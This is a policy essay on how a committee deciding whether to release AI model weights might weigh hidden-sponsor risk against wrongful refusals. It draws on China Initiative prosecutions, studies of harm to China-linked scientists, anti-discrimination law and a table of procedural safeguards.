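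Many philosophers think that even a high probability is not enough to find against someone if it comes only from statistics about a group. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, but it seems wrong to let the organisers win a lawsuit against one on that basis alone. Some scholars reject this intuition as a bias against statistics. Still, a committee that refuses someone mainly because of her university should tell her that it could not approve the request, without implying that it has found something out about her.

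The committee must also assign values to C1 and C2, which are hard to compare. The National Research Council advised against using formal cost-benefit analysis to settle polygraph policy, partly because no scientific method could put spying and staff morale on one scale. The 50-to-1 ratio is a similar judgment, and it should vary from model to model. If the committee can offer hosted access, it can refuse on weaker evidence, because a wrongful refusal then harms the requester less.

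Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. A committee could make this mistake with requesters whose sponsors would only use the model for ordinary research. If it has already left them out of p, it should not also lower C2 because of them.

### Why people disagree about strictness

Some people would exclude whole categories of requesters, some would review each case according to its risk, and some would give the weights to almost anyone. They could all accept the formula and still disagree about which numbers to put in it.

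Governments already deny research funding to projects with certain foreign ties. GAO notes that NASA does not let grant applicants work bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company on a project. NSERC (2024), one of Canada's research councils, says that under Canadian policy, one researcher with an affiliation of concern is enough to disqualify an application in a sensitive field.

The argument for refusing weights to whole groups is that hidden sponsorship may be much more common in some groups than in others. Suppose 400 requesters are at listed universities, and 8 of the 10 requesters with hidden sponsors are among them. The base rate in that group is 2%, which is just high enough to justify refusing all 400 without opening a file if a mistaken release is 50 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. The rule is easy to apply and does not depend on the reviewers' skill. Applicants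 know about it in advance, and a refusal does not suggest that they personally did anything wrong. Supporters can also point out that a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken refusal, cannot be reversed.

The same rule refuses 392 innocent people, nearly twice as many as the first check wrongly flags. It would also become less useful over time, because a sponsor could choose a requester with a different stated affiliation, leaving mostly innocent people in the excluded group.

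If each missed hidden sponsor counts as 50 wrongful refusals, risk-based review, which Xueying Han of Digital Science favours, does the least total harm in the example. Approving everyone gives 10 hidden sponsors the weights, which is equivalent to 500 wrongful refusals. Refusing everyone flagged by the first check turns away 200 innocent people and misses 2 hidden sponsors, for a total of 300. Adding the second review lowers the total to 210.

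But that advantage depends on error rates that nobody has measured. If reviewers are easily fooled and mistakenly clear more than about half of the true cases, the committee would do better to skip the second review and refuse everyone flagged. That would also be better if hidden sponsorship is common. If 100 requesters had hidden sponsors, for example, nearly 10% of the people the reviewers cleared would be true cases.

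Supporters of open access can reply that C2 should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If a sponsor can download an equally capable model elsewhere, refusing Tolan would not stop the sponsor, and she would lose a project. Anthropic made a similar argument when it objected to the June order partly because other public models could find the same software flaws. Wider access also lets more scientists check results and build on them, so C1 includes losses to people who never applied.

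They can also argue that a sponsor needs only one copy. The two-stage review has a 60% chance of stopping each hidden requester. If all ten work for the same sponsor and their chances are independent, the committee has less than a 1% chance of stopping them all. If it caught six, its records would look like a success even though the sponsor had obtained the model.

That is a strong argument against relying on screening, but it supports publishing the weights only if the model is fairly harmless or something similar is already public. If a model is dangerous and has no public equivalent, the same calculation is a reason not to send the weights to outside researchers at all.

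The easiest of these questions is whether comparable weights are public. A committee could test the best downloadable models on the tasks it worries about and see how far they fall short of the requested model. The answer will change as developers publish new models, so someone the committee rightly refused in March might have a good case for approval by December.

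## What have false accusations cost, and what protects against them?

A scientist whom a committee wrongly refuses may be able to apply again months later, but scientists whom the US government accused of hiding ties to China have found it much harder to recover, even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court threw them out.

The Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases and at least 150 defendants, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025), a student newspaper. About three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction, though some were still awaiting trial. By then prosecutors had moved from espionage towards "research integrity" cases, accusing scientists of breaking disclosure rules. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against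 Asian Americans* reports that prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin.

Many of these cases ended in convictions for only part of what prosecutors had alleged. Thomas (2022), in *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down*, describes a materials scientist at Texas A&M University who admitted making false statements to NASA in exchange for prosecutors dropping fraud and conspiracy charges. He had already served his 13-month sentence. A jury acquitted a mathematician at Southern Illinois University of hiding a Chinese tie from the National Science Foundation but convicted him of leaving a Chinese bank account off his tax returns, for which he got a year's probation and a $600 fine. Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) reports that prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an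 engineer at the University of Arkansas, who pleaded guilty to one false statement to the FBI. A count of convictions includes all three men, although only the first admitted deceiving a funder.

### Chen, Hu and Tao

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 on allegations that he had left information out of a grant application. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, Rollins (2022), in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*, announced that her office was dropping the case because it could no longer prove the charges. The office had obtained new information about whether the alleged omissions were material to the grant review. Rollins did not say whether Chen had the ties prosecutors had alleged.

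The prosecutors were still learning what mattered to the grant reviewers a year after they arrested him. A committee can avoid this mistake by deciding what it would do with each answer before it puts a question on the form.

The case against Anming Hu depended on unclear disclosure rules. Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, had contracts with the Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month, and he was expected to work there at least two months a year. He did not list the post on his university's disclosure forms. But *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) notes that the university's form gave payments of more than $10,000 as an example of what to report. Two months' work would have paid Hu about $9,400, which is below that figure.

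Hu had also told his contacts at a NASA laboratory about his collaborations in China. They and university officials deleted the Chinese institutions from his funding application, explaining that NASA's rules barred such work. Someone who saw only the final application could have thought Hu was hiding the collaborations. A committee that finds an omission in a form should therefore ask who filled in the form.

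The FBI first suspected Anming Hu of espionage and of secretly joining the Thousand Talents program, and both suspicions proved unfounded. It admitted at his trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. By then he had been out of work for 11 months. He was a Canadian citizen, and his university had fired him because he could not renew his US work permit after his arrest.

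Franklin Tao's case is harder to call a false accusation, although it began with one. A visiting scholar at the University of Kansas, angry about an authorship dispute, threatened to report Tao as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. He ignored her, and she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then impersonated other people to make further allegations. The appeals court's ruling, *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024), recounts that the FBI found no evidence of espionage but did find signs of a second full-time professorship at Fuzhou University in China.

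Tao had applied for the post through a Chinese state talent program, received a certificate of appointment and begun recruiting a research team. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he ever signed the contract. He asked one colleague whether he could go part-time in Kansas, and acknowledged that saying nothing would be "problematic if this thing were ever looked into". He told another that the offer came from a German university. He then left the disclosure section of his university's form blank and spent most of the next eight months in China.

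Prosecutors brought ten charges against Tao and later withdrew two. The jury acquitted him of four, the trial judge threw out three, and the appeals court rejected the last because of the timing of the form. Bochen Han, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, quotes Tao as saying that 1,786 days passed between his arrest and that ruling. He went four years without an income and ended up millions of dollars in debt, according to Report on Research Compliance.

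The same evidence would have given a committee good reason to distrust Tao's form, but not to call him a spy. The committee could have refused him the weights because his answer was incomplete, and he would have lost a project rather than five years. An anonymous tip can justify looking at the evidence, but a committee should not count the tip itself as evidence. Tao's tipster invented the espionage, though a check of his outside jobs would have found a real problem.

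### The dropped visa-fraud cases

In July 2020 the Justice Department announced visa-fraud charges against several Chinese researchers whom it accused of hiding their work for the PLA. One of them, Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, had answered "No" to the visa form's question about whether she had ever served in the military. The FBI found a photograph of her in uniform and references to her employment at the Chinese air force's medical university, and prosecutors described her as a uniformed officer.

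Tang replied that she had been a civilian researcher at a military medical facility and had told UC Davis so, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ's "China Initiative" Falters* (2021). The defence also argued that her publications openly named the military university, according to Inside Higher Ed.

Prosecutors dropped her case in July 2021, days before the trial. They then moved to drop three similar cases against researchers who had worked at Stanford University and the University of California's San Francisco and Los Angeles campuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021). Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021) put the total at five. Defence lawyers had obtained FBI memos in which analysts questioned whether the visa form was clear. Judges had also thrown out parts of two cases because FBI agents had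 not properly told the researchers of their right to remain silent.

Neither problem concerns where the researchers worked. Tang's own account placed her in a military institution, and the dispute was about whether a civilian employee there had "served". Even if an affiliation is real, criminal charges can fail because a question was vague, agents broke the rules or the omission was not material. Conversely, evidence of an affiliation does not show that a court was wrong about the law. Three years after a Norwegian court overturned Hu Xiaoxiang's expulsion, for example, Joske published evidence that Hu worked for a missile university.

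The FBI analysts also took a mixed view. They thought the PLA was "almost certainly" using some deliberate obfuscation to get people into the United States, but that officials often could not tell whether an individual meant to deceive. The Scientist reports that they also found little evidence linking dishonest visa applications to illegal technology transfer. A committee that asked "Who employs you, and does a military body run it?" would have avoided most of the argument about Tang. If she had named her employer, the committee could have refused her under a rule about military institutions without accusing her of anything.

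### Scientists whom nobody accused

The investigations also affected the work of many scientists who were never under suspicion. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written at least one paper with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. In 2018, NIH began writing to universities about foreign ties. From 2019 to 2021, the scientists with Chinese collaborations published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison predicted, and those papers attracted about 10% fewer citations.

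By July 2021 NIH had investigated 214 scientists. Even if all of them belonged to the first group, they would make up only 0.6% of it, too few to explain the drop. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, twelve scientists described losing NIH money, finding it harder to recruit students and collaborators from China, and avoiding new projects with Chinese partners.

The fall in citations may overstate the damage to science, because scientists who stop working with Chinese colleagues may also lose citations from them. The China Initiative started in the same year as the NIH letters, so the study cannot cleanly separate their effects. But the decline started before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain why it began.

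*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the first group and 64% of those who stopped.

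Many scientists changed topics, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that switching reduced the loss of funding on average, but not for Asian scientists, younger scientists or those in sensitive fields. Their data do not show how much of the loss came from funders rejecting applications and how much from scientists applying less often.

A survey suggests that reluctance to apply for federal grants was part of it. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. The survey was done for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy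 group that formed after Chen's arrest, and people chose whether to respond. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations.

For an access committee, the most useful result is that 84% of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form. If requesting weights seems to carry the same risk, some honest scientists will never apply, and the committee will not know to count them as false positives.

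Driving scientists away can also harm security. Xie and colleagues found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China was already growing before 2018, and grew faster afterwards in most fields. Among them was Song-Chun Zhu, who had directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and went on to lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Money and prestige also drew people back, so the China Initiative cannot explain every departure.

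Defence lawyers think the pressure on China-linked researchers has returned. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who reported a "large uptick" in investigations of these researchers, most of which had not led to charges. Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal officers had asked questions there. The timing does not show that the questioning caused the death.

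### Real violations and unequal attention

Defenders of the investigations can point out that NIH found serious violations in 86% of the cases it took up with universities, and no violation in under 4%. They also argue that hiding a job or grant harms a funder even if nobody steals anything. Agency officials testified at Tao's trial that they need to know about a researcher's other support to judge whether he has time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for it. The Justice Department went further, arguing that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research.

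Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urges five government departments to expand checks on academics with "clear or suspected ties to Beijing". He would also block joint projects with Chinese institutions that work with the country's military. The ban on joint projects depends on what an institution does. The expanded checks, however, would let a suspicion justify searching for evidence to support it, and a committee would need a much clearer test to apply them fairly.

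One objection from critics is that the punishment was out of proportion, even if the violations were real. The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang, a genetics researcher, on the day of his arrest in May 2020, and prosecutors dropped the charges 14 months later. His lawyer said he had disclosed his Chinese funding, but not where NIH was looking. The clinic later paid $7.6 million to settle allegations that it had not disclosed his foreign support. The settlement suggests that the government's suspicion had some basis, though a hospital that relies on federal grants has other reasons to settle. Either way, a corrected form and a repayment would have dealt with the funder's loss. According to his lawyer, Wang could not find another job in the United States and had to return to China.

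The other objection concerns whom investigators chose to examine. Suppose two groups of 1,000 scientists each include 50 people with undeclared foreign jobs. If investigators check 400 people in the first group and 40 in the second, they will find about 20 of them in the first and 2 in the second. The first group will look ten times as dishonest even though every finding is correct.

Valdez and colleagues report that 202 of the 273 scientists in NIH's cases (74%) described themselves as Asian. They call this unsurprising because the Chinese government recruits heavily among such scientists. That is a reasonable explanation for part of the pattern, but it does not show how many similar violations NIH missed among scientists with undeclared posts in other countries, such as Germany. GAO found that allegations against people of different races led to findings of violations at similar rates,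 but this does not show what NIH missed either, because it covers only people someone had already reported.

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that the share of defendants of Chinese descent rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards. The study inferred ethnicity from names. The increase could reflect more theft for China, prosecutors looking harder for it, or both.

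In August 2024 NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers, who "may feel targeted and alienated". *Pandora's Box* quotes her as calling this an unintended consequence. She still supported NIH's efforts against serious breaches. NIH would not call the statement an apology and said it had taken no part in the China Initiative. Peter Zeidenberg, who represented Tao and Wang, called NIH's enforcement "counter-productive and unnecessarily punitive". The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had worked with NIH on the announcement, hoped that written policies would reduce racial bias.

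### When an affiliation stands in for ethnicity

A committee can treat people unequally without asking about race. Degrees from Chinese universities, Chinese-language papers, visits to Shanghai and co-authors in China are all more common among scientists of Chinese descent, most of whom have no hidden sponsor. In Jia and colleagues' study, about 53% of the scientists with Asian surnames had a Chinese co-author, compared with about 27% of the rest. A rule that flagged every scientist with a Chinese co-author would flag those with Asian surnames about twice as often, even if every reviewer applied it identically.

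The sample includes only life scientists with foreign co-authors, so the ratio will differ elsewhere. A committee can reduce the problem by asking whether the requester currently works for a military body or receives money from one, and using co-authorship only to help find such ties. Some difference between groups may remain, because armed forces recruit among particular populations, but a flag would then rest on something the requester had done or agreed to.

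In the United States, an outside requester who alleged discrimination would probably rely on Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, including with private companies. A licence to use weights is a contract, and the Supreme Court has interpreted "race" in that law to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. She would have to prove that the committee discriminated intentionally and would otherwise have approved her. A reviewer's instruction to look harder at Chinese names could be strong evidence of intent, but a neutral rule that excluded more Asian scientists would probably survive such a claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would rarely help her, because it covers employers' treatment of staff and job applicants.

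Which other laws apply depends on who runs the committee. A university that receives federal money may not discriminate by race, colour or national origin in its programs. California, where most leading AI developers are headquartered according to Just Security, also forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status. Export rules can still require a developer to treat some nationalities differently. In that case, it would be sensible for export staff to handle the passport and for the people judging hidden sponsorship not to see it.

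The United States has no single privacy law for this kind of screening. Just Security describes a patchwork of state rules on privacy, background reports and automated decisions. California's notice rules for employers' background reports would mostly not apply to a committee that only reads a requester's papers. But the state's general privacy law lets residents ask larger companies what information the companies hold about them, and a European requester like Mira Tolan would probably have broader rights to see her file. Reviewers should therefore write their notes assuming the requester may read them.

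### What each safeguard costs

A private committee can damage someone's career if its suspicion reaches an employer or another developer, even though it cannot arrest anyone. Most of the protections below are easy to adopt, but each gives a dishonest requester some advantage.

| Safeguard | Mistake it guards against | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| The same checks for everyone | Reviewers search harder when a name looks foreign | Less time for the requesters who seem most risky |
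| Written criteria | A requester breaks a rule she could not have known about | A front can prepare for the published tests |
| Notice and a chance to reply | The committee never hears an innocent explanation | A dishonest requester learns which evidence gave her away |
| Appeal to a different reviewer | One person's misreading decides the case | A sponsor gets a second attempt |
| Confidentiality | An employer dismisses someone over a suspicion | The committee cannot question colleagues who might know of a hidden tie |
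| No sharing of refusals as findings of guilt | One doubtful refusal leads to several more | A refused front can try another developer |
| Published error counts | The committee repeats its mistakes unnoticed | Very small counts could reveal individual cases |

Checking everyone the same way also improves security. White scientists accounted for 53 of NIH's 273 cases, including Charles Lieber, the best-known person convicted under the China Initiative. A committee that searched hard only when it saw a Chinese name would have missed them. A committee can still investigate further when it finds a second affiliation or an unexplained grant, as long as it would do the same for anyone.

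Notifying the requester of a concern has the most serious drawback, because once a committee asks about a laboratory's staff page, somebody can take the page down. The committee should therefore save copies before it writes to her. It can then show her the document that raised the concern without explaining how it found the document. If the concern rests on a confidential tip that the committee cannot disclose, she has no fair chance to answer, and the committee should look for public evidence of the same tie or offer her hosted access.

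Honest people also need a way to correct mistakes. Jim Gates, then president of the American Physical Society, asked the government in 2021 for a "window" in which researchers could fix past omissions on disclosure forms. A committee could invite corrections at any time before its decision and not hold them against a requester who volunteers them. A correction made only after the committee asks should carry less weight, because a liar might wait to see whether the committee noticed anything. But it should not count as proof of deceit, since Hu and Wang may both have misunderstood what a form required.

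An appeal adds little security risk if the developer withholds the weights until the appeal ends. The new reviewer should see the original evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, and the committee could limit each requester to one appeal unless new documents appear.

Sharing refusals between developers is harder to get right. When a single release could do great harm, a committee may refuse people who are very probably innocent, and a second developer that saw only the word "refused" could mistake a precaution for a finding of guilt. But if developers shared nothing, a front institution refused by one could apply to the next. Developers could share what they learn about institutions, such as a Chinese abstract showing that an institute is part of a military university, and leave out the names of people they refused on suspicion. They could name a requester who had forged a document,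 after giving her a chance to contest the finding.

Published error counts are useful only if the committee keeps its definitions stable and updates old cases. NIH reported finding no violation in 17 of 258 cases in May 2024 but in only 10 of 273 two years later, and did not explain why the number had fallen. Its 2024 summary also named two scientists whom prosecutors had charged, without mentioning that both prosecutions had failed. A committee should report how many requesters it flagged, how many it cleared after a reply and how many refusals it reversed on appeal, and it should correct those numbers when a suspicion turns out to be wrong.
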